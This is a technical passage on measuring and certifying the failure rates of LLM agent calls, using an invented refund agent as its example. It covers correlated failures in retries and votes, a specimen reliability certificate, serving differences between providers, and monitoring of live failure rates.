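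Suppose the refund agent has three call sites. The details call checks whether any information is missing. In 75% of cases it asks the customer a question, and the reply leads to another details call. Otherwise the refund call follows. In 20% of cases the refund call requests a photograph and the case goes back to the details call, and in the other 80% the letter call finishes the task. With invented failure rates of 0.2%, 0.33% and 0.46%, the equations are

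x_D = 0.998 · (0.75x_D + 0.25x_R)
x_R = 0.9967 · (0.2x_D + 0.8x_L)
x_L = 0.9954.

They give x_D = 98.15%, so 1.85% of tasks fail.

| Call site | Failure rate per call | Average calls per task | Tasks that would fail if this site never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details | 0.2% | 5 | 0.87% |
| Refund | 0.33% | 1.25 | 1.45% |
| Letter | 0.46% | 1 | 1.40% |

Details calls have the lowest failure rate but matter most, because an average task contains five of them. Multiplying each site's failure rate by its average number of calls gives nearly the same answer without any equations: 1%, 0.41% and 0.46%, or 1.87% in total. Cheung developed this kind of sensitivity analysis to find the modules most worth testing.

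In this model, the transition probabilities are the usage profile. If the details call returns a question 85% of the time instead of 75%, the average task has more than eight details calls and 2.5% of tasks fail, even though no call site is less reliable than before.

Cheung's model assumes that a call site has the same failure rate on every visit. This is doubtful, because the fifth details call has a longer history in its input than the first. Hamlet and colleagues handle loops by recalculating the input profile on each pass, until so few runs remain in the loop that they can be ignored. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) describes a simpler correction by Krishnamurthy and Mathur, who count repeated visits to a component as only k visits. If k is 1, five details calls add 0.2% to the task's failure rate instead of 1%. To choose k, the builder would need records of whole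 tasks, which would already show how often tasks fail.

### Working back from a requirement

Suppose the shop requires 95% of 20-call tasks to finish without a failed call. If calls fail independently, each can fail with probability at most 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.256%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,169 test calls without a failure.

The builder doesn't have to assume that calls within a task fail independently. A failure rate of 0.25% per call is low enough however the failures cluster, because 20 × 0.25% is 5%. Certifying that rate takes 1,197 clean test calls, only 28 more than with the assumption, but the test calls must still come from different tasks.

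Call sites don't need equal allowances. In the three-site agent, it is enough that

5p_D + 1.25p_R + p_L ≤ 5%.

The letter call could fail 2% of the time if the details call failed on at most 0.4% of calls and the refund call on at most 0.8%. A builder can therefore allow a higher failure rate on harder calls by setting stricter limits on the calls that run most often.

But as with input classes, testing each site separately multiplies the number of calls. With four sites, showing that each one's failure rate is below 0.25% takes 4,788 clean calls, compared with 1,197 for a single test that samples the sites in proportion to their use. The extra calls are worth making only if the builder expects to rearrange the sites or use them in another agent.

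### Checking and repair

A checker that catches and repairs 80% of failures reduces the refund agent's failure rate from 0.33% to 0.066% per call. If calls are independent, 98.7% of 20-call tasks then succeed, up from 93.6%. The checker would have to repair 23% of failures for 95% of these tasks to succeed, and 85% of failures for 99% to succeed.

These figures assume that the checker never harms a correct response. Let c be the share of failures it repairs and g the share of correct responses it turns into failures. The new failure rate is

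p′ = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)g.

| Correct responses the checker ruins | Failure rate per call | 20-call tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 96.7% |
| 0.19% | 0.26% | 95.0% |
| 0.26% | 0.33% | 93.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.56% | 89.3% |

If false alarms ruin more than 0.26% of good responses, the agent would do better without a checker. Whether a false alarm ruins a response depends on what happens next. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses and hands each one to a clerk. If the requirement forbids needless handovers, the result is the last row of the table. If the shop allows them, the false alarms only take up clerks' time, in roughly one task in ten.

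The catch rate also depends on the input. Suppose a model-based checker catches 95% of failures in class A, 85% in class B and 60% in class C, because it tends to fail on the same customer histories as the model it checks. It would catch 76% of failures at the shop but only 65% at the marketplace. A fixed rule that compares the refund with the price of the damaged items doesn't read the history, so it should be less likely to fail on the same messages, provided the list of damaged items doesn't come from the model.

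### Why retries and votes disappoint

Dependence between failures has little effect on the reliability of a chain of steps but a large effect on that of backups. Kristiansen illustrates this with a phone service that finds a position by satellite, which fails 1% of the time, and falls back on mobile and wireless networks, which fail 0.1% of the time. If failures are independent or positively related, both methods fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 requests. The service also needs the satellite component and the component that logs its result to work in sequence, and the probability that both work is between 98.99% and 99.00%.

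Retries and votes both guard against failures by calling the same model more than once. A retry depends on some sign that the first attempt failed, such as a missing bracket, so it can't help with a wrong refund of €36 that looks correct. A vote works without such a sign, but it takes three calls for every decision and a way to tell which answers agree. In the next table, we assume that no attempt has an earlier answer in its input and that calls within a class fail independently.

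| | Shop | Shop, if all failures were independent | Marketplace | Marketplace, if all failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call fails | 0.33% | 0.33% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Two attempts both fail | 0.0137% | 0.0011% | 0.13% | 0.038% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.039% | 0.0033% | 0.37% | 0.11% |

The shop's figure for two attempts is

0.90 × 0.001² + 0.08 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.08² = 0.0137%.

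About 93% of these double failures come from class C, although it contains only 2% of the calls. When a first attempt has failed, the message is probably difficult, so the second attempt fails 4.1% of the time instead of 0.33%.

D. E. Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published the general formula in 1985, for programs that several teams write from one specification. In their version, q(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For repeated calls, it is the probability that the model fails on x. In both cases, two attempts fail together with probability

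E[q²] = p² + Var(q),

where E is the average over the usage profile and Var the variance. The attempts are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes double failures more common than p² predicts, even if the teams never speak to each other.

Voting still removes most of the shop's failures in this example, from 0.33% to 0.039%. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every class C message fails 8% of the time. If the model instead misreads the same 8% of those messages every time and handles the rest correctly, two attempts both fail on 0.16% of all calls, and voting fails at that same rate regardless of the number of votes.

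*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that as a vote takes more samples, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which the model is wrong more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is wrong exactly half the time. The paper's example is a ledger transaction with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12 between samples. If correlated failures come from common shocks that affect all samples at once, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 0.7%. Other patterns with the same correlation can leave it as high as 3.1%. A builder who has measured only the correlation therefore can't predict how well a vote will work.

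Comparing the votes can itself go wrong. *More Agents, More Reliable?* adds this to the calculation: *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) writes the system's failure probability as

θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ,

where θ_V is the voter's own failure probability and Φ the probability that too many agents fail together. Suppose three models each fail 0.33% of the time and a fifth of those failures have a shared cause. Then Φ is about 0.07%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A program that compares refund sums adds almost nothing to this. Letters need a person or a model to decide which versions agree, and if that comparison fails 0.1% of the time, it causes more failures than the three models do together.

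### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's result is mathematical, so an experiment was needed to find out how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson reported one in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

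The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the versions had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

Some of these failures came from the same gap in understanding. A programmer can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis that every shared fault occurred at both universities, so contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that a calculation that assumes versions fail independently overstates the reliability of using several. They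 limited this conclusion to the one small program they studied and did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail on the same input, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs mistakenly used the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle enclosing them. Changing the agent product often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

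Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. Voting helped here mainly by protecting against the choice of a poor program, which matters when a builder doesn't know which one is poor.

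### Votes among different models

Using several models instead of one changes the formula slightly. If models A and B fail on input x with probabilities q_A(x) and q_B(x), both fail with probability

p_A · p_B + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are difficult for both models. It could be negative if each model did well on the inputs where the other did badly, and a vote would then work better than independence predicts. Recent measurements give little reason to expect a negative covariance.

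- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify it.
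- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that majority votes brought less than half the gain that independence predicts. Mixing models worked better than sampling one model repeatedly, but no mixture beat the best single model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

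The forecasting result is probably the least relevant to refund calls. When an event surprises everyone, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even between models that reason quite differently. The comparisons with the best single model are also slightly biased against voting, because the researchers identified that model after seeing the results, whereas a shop has to choose one beforehand.

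Even models with little in common may fail together when they read the same wrong document. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about shared search indexes, tools and data feeds. For example, an outdated refund policy would mislead three models even if each came from a different company.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats the use of different vendors as weak evidence that failures are independent, and asks builders to measure independence again after every model update. The shop can run two models on the same 10,000 messages and count how often both fail. If each model fails on 33 messages, we would expect about 0.1 shared failures if they were independent, so even three would be strong evidence against independence. But showing that the joint rate is as low as 0.0011% would take about 275,000 messages without a shared failure. In *The Infeasibility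 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the same obstacle at the much lower failure rates that aircraft need, where no experiment can justify assuming independence.

A builder can avoid the assumption by treating the three calls and the voter as one component. The assessor then tests the voted answer, using the same formulas as for a single call. Each test requires three model calls but still only one verdict.

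### A million steps without an error

Despite these results, voting succeeded in one large experiment. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The system solved the 20-disc version, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used a separate model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded responses that were too long or had the wrong format, since these suggested confused reasoning.

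If wrong answers all agree with one another, a vote that ends when one answer leads by k goes wrong with probability

qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

If each step has a 0.33% failure rate, about 3,300 of a million single calls would fail. If each step instead repeats the call until one answer leads by three votes, the failure probability per step falls to about 1 in 28 million, and the whole million-step run would succeed 96% of the time.

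The result depends on the steps being about equally difficult. Suppose the average is still 0.33%, but the steps have the refund agent's 90/8/2 mix of classes. A lead of three votes would then leave about 14 failures, nearly all in class C, and the chance of a perfect run would be about one in a million. A lead of seven would fix this, but only if no step fails more than half the time.

The puzzle has other features that a refund lacks. Meyerson and colleagues put the solution rule in the prompt, so the model only had to apply it. A short text described the whole position, each position had one correct next move, and a program could check whether votes matched exactly. Nothing happened outside the puzzle during voting. A few lines of ordinary code also solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. The refund agent comes closest to these conditions in narrow steps such as copying an order number, and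 a builder may prefer ordinary code for those steps too.

### Measuring agents directly

An assessor can run the whole agent instead of predicting task failures from individual calls. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, having excluded 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors. Accuracy improved considerably over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA.

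One part of that score, outcome consistency, matters for retries. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its runs of a task, the task scores (2s − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, which should remove deliberate randomness.

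Low consistency is bad for a customer, who can't predict whether the agent will succeed on a given run. But it also means that a retry may succeed where the first run failed, whereas an agent with perfect consistency repeats all its failures. The consistency score therefore shows whether to spend money on retries or on fixing the cases the agent always gets wrong. Neither this score nor the overall score, which averages consistency with robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates, is a failure probability.

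Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide rare but serious violations. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. But the benchmark's 26 tasks are too few to certify a low failure rate. An agent that passed all of them could still fail on up to 10.9% of such tasks, at 95% confidence. Running each task five times barely lowers that bound if outcomes depend mainly on the task.

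### Constant hazard and long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to test, so builders would like to predict their success from shorter ones. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple rule based on METR's data on task length. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a human would need, its success rate falls like the remaining share of a radioactive substance:

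S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the series model with minutes in place of calls. It predicts that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as T, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

Later results don't fit the rule well. In late 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 27 minutes. A constant hazard would have put the 80% value at 93 minutes. The gap is large, but METR gets both values from one fitted curve that doesn't have the shape a constant hazard would produce, so this is a weaker test than separate measurements would be.

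Variation in difficulty can produce such a gap. Suppose each refund task stays in one input class. The average failure rate is 0.33% on the first call. Difficult tasks tend to fail early, so among tasks that survive 20 calls, the rate on the next call is only 0.19%. For a very long task, success would fall to 80% after 142 calls and to 50% after 588, a ratio of about a quarter rather than the third that a constant hazard predicts. Sinha and colleagues observed an opposite effect, in which errors make later errors more likely and the failure rate rises during a run. An assessor who extrapolates from short tasks would need to know which effect is stronger.

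### Certifying the task or the call

For the shop's requirement that 95% of 20-call tasks succeed, testing whole tasks takes about as many calls as testing single calls. If all 59 randomly chosen tasks succeed, the true success rate is at least 95% with 95% confidence. That test takes 1,180 calls, compared with 1,197 for a test of single calls that allows for clustering. Judging whole tasks is much cheaper. At $30 an hour, a clerk who spends ten minutes on each task costs $295, while one who spends two minutes on each of 1,197 responses costs $1,197.

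In a test of whole tasks, failed calls that are repaired also don't count against the agent. The agent whose checker fixes 80% of failures succeeds on 98.7% of tasks, well above the requirement, but its model still fails on 0.33% of calls, so it would almost always fail a test of the raw calls. It has a 46% chance of passing the 59-task test and a 78% chance of passing a test that allows two failures in 124 tasks.

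The shop should therefore certify the whole task when its agent is fixed, it can run enough realistic tasks, and it mainly wants to know whether customers get the right refund, especially if the agent uses checkers, retries or votes. The benefit of these depends on how failures coincide.

A rate per call is more useful to a supplier whose model goes into many agents, or to a builder who needs to find the weakest site. It is also the practical choice when tasks last for weeks, or when a single call can do serious harm. A payment to the wrong person is a level 4 failure even if a clerk recovers the money and the task ends well. The shop may therefore want a separate bound on such failures at the refund site, even if it also certifies a rate for the whole task.

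## What the certificate says and when it lapses

A shop that wants a certified failure rate for its refund call needs a document that an outsider can check and that makes clear when the rate stops applying. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims that specify the promised properties, the level of dependability and the assumptions about the environment. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the evidence should cost no more than a tenth of assembling it. The report also gives the example of guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. When engineers reused it in Ariane 5, the assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically.

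### A specimen certificate

Everything in this certificate is invented. "Supplier" means the company that runs the model, and "builder" means the shop.

| Entry | Content | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 0.6% of refund calls fail, and fewer than 0.07% fail at level 4 (a payment wrong by more than €50, or to the wrong person); 95% confidence in each | Builder |
| Configuration, model | Exact model version and serving software; filters; no caching; no routing to other models | Supplier |
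| Configuration, program | Versions of the prompt, tool definitions and refund policy; sampling settings | Builder |
| Input domain | One customer message in English, up to 2,000 words, with a complete order record | Builder |
| Input classes and weights | A 90%, B 8%, C 2%, counted over 60,000 calls | Supplier for the sorting rules, builder for the weights |
| Failure | Wrong tool, order, sum or format; needless refusal or handover; skipped eligibility check; no response within 30 seconds | Builder |
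| Oracle | A model judge flags responses and a clerk reviews every flag; the judge caught 190 of 200 planted failures | Builder |
| Test design | One live response from each of 10,000 cases over six months; a case's chance of selection was proportional to its number of refund calls | Builder |
| Result | 31 confirmed failures, none at level 4; upper bounds of 0.48% and 0.04% | Builder |
| Exclusions | Messages written to deceive the model; gift vouchers; errors in the order record or the payment program | Builder |
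| Monitoring | Class counts, and a running test on judged live calls | Builder |
| Expiry | After twelve months, or earlier if the configuration changes, the monitoring raises a confirmed alarm, or class C exceeds 3% of calls | Builder |

The upper bound of 0.48% allows for chance in both the test results and the estimate of the judge's detection rate. With 31 confirmed failures in 10,000 calls, the rate of failures the judge can catch is at most 0.44%, at 97.5% confidence. The judge's detection rate is at least 91%, also at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.44% by 91% gives 0.48%, and the chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes and that the planted failures were as easy to catch as real ones.

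The shop claims 0.6% instead of 0.48% to leave room for small shifts in its customers' messages. If class C grows from 2% to 3% of calls, the recalculated bound rises to about 0.6%. A claim of 0.5% would lapse when class C reached about 2.1% of calls, which could happen in any busy month.

The supplier can describe the running model and provide sorting rules from its data sheet. Only the shop knows its prompt, its refund policy and its customers, so an outside assessor has to get the remaining entries from the shop or measure them there. The shop has to trust the supplier's description, because the interface usually shows it little more than a model name. If a supplier won't disclose its serving software, the certificate should record that gap.

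### A claim that fails although the estimate passes

Zhao gives a similar record for his billing example, where the claim is about failures of severity 3 or higher per conversation. The billing service answers from approved documents and can recommend transferring a customer to a person, but can't change accounts. The record also has entries for how customers phrase their requests and for dependence between conversations, which are handled through sampling in the refund certificate. To accept the service, the assessor needs a 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5%. In Zhao's hypothetical numbers, the estimate is 1.8% but the bound is 2.9%, so the assessor refuses the claim.

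Zhao doesn't give the number of conversations, but 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would produce both figures. A service that fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations would do this well or better about 15% of the time. If the assessor accepted such results, too many services at or above the limit would get a certificate.

The refusal does not show that the true rate is above 2.5%, because the 95% lower bound from the same 12 failures is only 1.0%. Even a service with a true rate of 1.8% would usually fail this test. To pass, it would need at most nine failures in 667 conversations, which happens about a quarter of the time. With the same proportion of failures, about 1,450 conversations would have been enough to accept the claim. The company can therefore run a larger test, provided its rules account for the second chance to pass.

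### What ends validity

Zhao distinguishes changes to the service from changes to its use or measurement, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The kind of change also determines how much work the shop has to repeat.

| Change | What it affects | What the assessor has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The failure rate in every class, and the histories in later inputs | The whole test |
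| Changed prompt or tool | The same | The whole test |
| Same weights from another provider | Serving software, filters and sampling, and so possibly every class rate | The whole test |
| Shifted profile | The class weights | The calculation, plus tests in classes that have grown |
| Changed judge or failure definition | The measurement, but not the service | The judging of stored responses |

Changing providers can change a model's performance even when the weights are identical. Moonshot AI developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across providers. The company's K2 Vendor Verifier sends a provider a fixed set of requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, includes a version of the test that measures whether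 the provider calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does and whether the calls have a valid format.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports results for K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Each row covers about 4,000 requests.

| Where K2 ran | Tool calls | Invalid calls | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 0% |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 30 | 12% |
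| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 24% |

At first, vLLM left out the marker that starts the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. After the repairs, the model called tools about as often as it did on Moonshot's service, but it sometimes chose a tool that was not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that blocks the tokens for unavailable tools. A certificate for K2 on Moonshot's service would therefore depend on software that a buyer does not get with the weights.

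The post's text reports 971 valid calls and 316 errors, while its table reports 1,007 and 318, but the difference between the servers is far larger than this discrepancy. The experiment covers one installation, not the typical commercial provider. It also checks only the format of a call, so it can't show how often a refund of €24 would become one of €36.

Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its 2026 model K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls differences between the company's own service and other providers' "widespread" and traces many reported anomalies to wrong sampling settings. Running the checks one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also sells access to K2, so it benefits when buyers distrust its competitors, but the vLLM results make its complaint credible.

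### Faults and changes under the same model name

The configuration can also change without the shop changing anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude models' responses worse in August and September of that year. The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

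The effect varied by provider. On Amazon's service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's they stayed below 0.0004%. On Anthropic's service, follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the faults clustered in a few conversations. An assessor who tested during those weeks could have found quite different failure rates for the same model, depending on the provider and the hour.

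Anthropic did not publish how much more often the misrouted requests failed. If misrouted refund calls failed 5% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of calls would raise the shop's failure rate from 0.33% to 0.37%, and misrouting 16% would raise it to 1.1%. A test of 10,000 calls could easily miss the increase to 0.37%.

Another fault gives some evidence that responses can vary with server load. A compiler error occasionally made the software drop the most probable next token, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes, and batch sizes often depend on load. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its account is consistent with this because the variation was accidental. Its evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.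 An evaluation of whole tasks can therefore miss a rise in the failure rate per call.

A more recent case involved the program around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the company's coding agent and related products. The model interface that other companies use was unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The third added a line to the prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. This line passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after release. A builder who treats a shorter reply as a cosmetic change could make the same mistake, so the specimen certificate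 lapses at any change to the prompt.

### Watching the live failure rate

The shop has to keep judging live calls to notice unannounced changes. It can't repeat an ordinary significance test every day, because one of the tests will eventually give a false alarm. Zhao also notes that continuous monitoring needs rules for repeated decisions. One method is the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with failures and falls with successes.

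In an earlier example, a changed prompt at another call site raised the refund call's failure rate from 0.33% to 0.98%. For a normal rate p₀ and a raised rate p₁, each failure adds

ln(p₁ / p₀)

to the score, and each success adds

ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)),

which is negative. With p₀ = 0.33% and p₁ = 0.98%, these values are 1.09 and −0.0065. In whole points, a failure adds 166 and a success subtracts 1. The score never drops below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later problem. When the score reaches a chosen level, the shop investigates.

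| Alarm level | Judged calls between false alarms at 0.33%, on average | Judged calls before an alarm at 0.98%, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 498 points (three failures in a row) | 11,600 | 650 |
| 664 points (four) | 37,000 | 900 |
| 830 points (five) | 115,000 | 1,160 |

A higher alarm level makes false alarms much rarer but delays real ones only moderately. A shop that handles 10,000 refund calls a month and judges every one could use the highest level, with about one false alarm a year, and notice the rise after three or four days. If it judged only one call in ten, it would need the lowest level to notice the rise within three weeks, again with about one false alarm a year. The higher failure rate would have caused about 42 additional failures by then, compared with seven or eight if the shop judged every call. Judging every call costs roughly $100 a month at the prices used earlier for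 test calls, and most of that pays the clerk who reviews the flags.

These delays assume that a clerk confirms each failure before it enters the score. If the shop scored unreviewed flags instead, the judge's false alarms would change the two rates to 0.81% and 1.43%. The relative increase would be much smaller, so the shop would need about twice as many calls to detect it. The shop should also count at most one failure per case, because otherwise a single muddled case with three failed calls could trigger the lowest alarm.

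Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises only to the certified limit of 0.6%, reaching the highest alarm level takes about 4,700 judged calls on average, or two weeks of the shop's traffic. If the rate rises only to 0.50%, it takes about 10,500 calls.

### Faster signs of change

The shop can often detect the cause of a change sooner than its effect on the failure rate. The failure rate rose to 0.98% because class C grew from 2% to 10% of calls. If the calls came from different cases, a cumulative sum of class C calls would detect this growth after fewer than 100 calls, with false alarms no more frequent than at the highest level in the table. The shop wouldn't need a judge for this, because its sorting program already assigns each call a class.

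Statistical tests of the responses can reveal a different model behind the same name, which class counts can't. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, by sending the same short prompts, called probes, to a relay and a trusted service. For each probe, it counts the different responses from each service and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both services give responses with the same frequencies.

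A dishonest relay might recognise some probes and send only those to the advertised model. The evidence may then come from just a few of the remaining probes, so the test combines the p-values in a way that gives very small ones a large influence. It converts each p-value p to tan(π(½ − p)) and averages the results. If 49 probes have a p-value of 0.5 and one has 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

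Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, which a test could mistake for substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for a range of legitimate variation. Its test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services, which covered two model families. It detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, a few cents in charges and a few minutes of GPU time.

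This is far faster than waiting for failures. In the earlier example of a provider that sends a tenth of its calls to a cheaper model, the shop's failure rate rises from 0.33% to 0.50%, and the failure monitor needs about 10,500 judged calls to detect the rise. But a substitution test can't show whether the other model fails more often, and it will probably miss rare substitutions. Anthropic's first fault misrouted 0.8% of requests, much less than the 10% that Mei and colleagues report detecting.

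### How much old evidence counts for a new version

When the supplier retires a model, the shop has to start again with a new version, even if it has years of records for the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extend conservative Bayesian inference to two versions at once to calculate how much those records can contribute.

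The assessor states a probability 1 − α that the old version's failure rate is at most y, and a probability c that the new version is no worse than the old one. Both beliefs are true together with probability at least c − α. Before any tests of the new version, the probability that its next call fails is then at most

1 − (c − α)(1 − y),

because in the worst case the new version always fails when either belief is wrong. Tests without failures soon rule out such extreme cases. The next table applies the method to level 4 failures of the refund call. The invented assessor is 95% confident that the old version's rate is at most 0.05% and 90% confident that the new version is no worse.

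| Test calls without a level 4 failure | Highest probability that the next call fails at level 4 | The same probability from a uniform prior, without old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.056% | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 0.052% | 0.033% |

The old evidence helps a lot in the first thousand calls, but no number of further tests can bring this result below 0.05%. The assessor has expressed no belief that the old version's failure rate was lower than that, so the most pessimistic prior sets the old version's rate at exactly 0.05%. Littlewood and colleagues show that the result can fall further if the assessor gives both versions some probability of having no faults, but that belief is hard to defend for a language model. After about 2,000 calls, the uniform prior gives the lower number, though it is not a worst case.

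Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to instead use the whole probability distribution for the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old version's average failure rate is about 0.1%. After 100,000 tests without a failure, reusing the old distribution gives 0.001% for the new version. The worst case is 0.0135% if the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, and 0.0039% at 99% confidence.

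The reason is that very bad versions are easy to detect. If the old distribution includes some high failure rates, clean tests of the new version quickly rule them out. But a new version that improves on a bad old one could still fail often enough to matter, at a moderate rate that the tests can miss. The reused distribution gives that possibility too little weight.

The method is also less useful for ordinary failures of the refund call, because its formulas assume tests with no failures, and a model that fails on 0.33% of calls will rarely complete a thousand without one. The shop needs a new test for ordinary failures. Littlewood and colleagues also assume that the new version does the same job in the same environment. A more cautious model that asks more questions would change its own inputs, so the assessor's 90% has to cover the new mix of inputs as well as the new model. *Conservative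 Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends this work to claims that a system is proven in use or that a change leaves it at least as safe overall.

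## What standards, laws and contracts accept today

A shop with a certificate for its refund call may have to show it to a safety assessor, a regulator, a business partner or an insurer. The existing rules that come closest to specifying a failure rate per call are from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accident-prevention systems, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor.

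### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they must fail dangerously. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits for each level from the 2010 edition.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
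|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means that the function has to act at most once a year. The refund call is not a safety function, but it shows how the choice of column changes the result. An assessor who looked up its 0.33% failure rate in the low-demand column would find it in the range for SIL 2. But the shop makes 10,000 refund calls a month, about 14 an hour, so the hourly column would apply. The call fails about once every 22 hours, roughly 4,500 times the limit for SIL 1. Level 4 failures alone, in which the model overpays by a large amount or pays the wrong person, occur at almost 70 times that limit.

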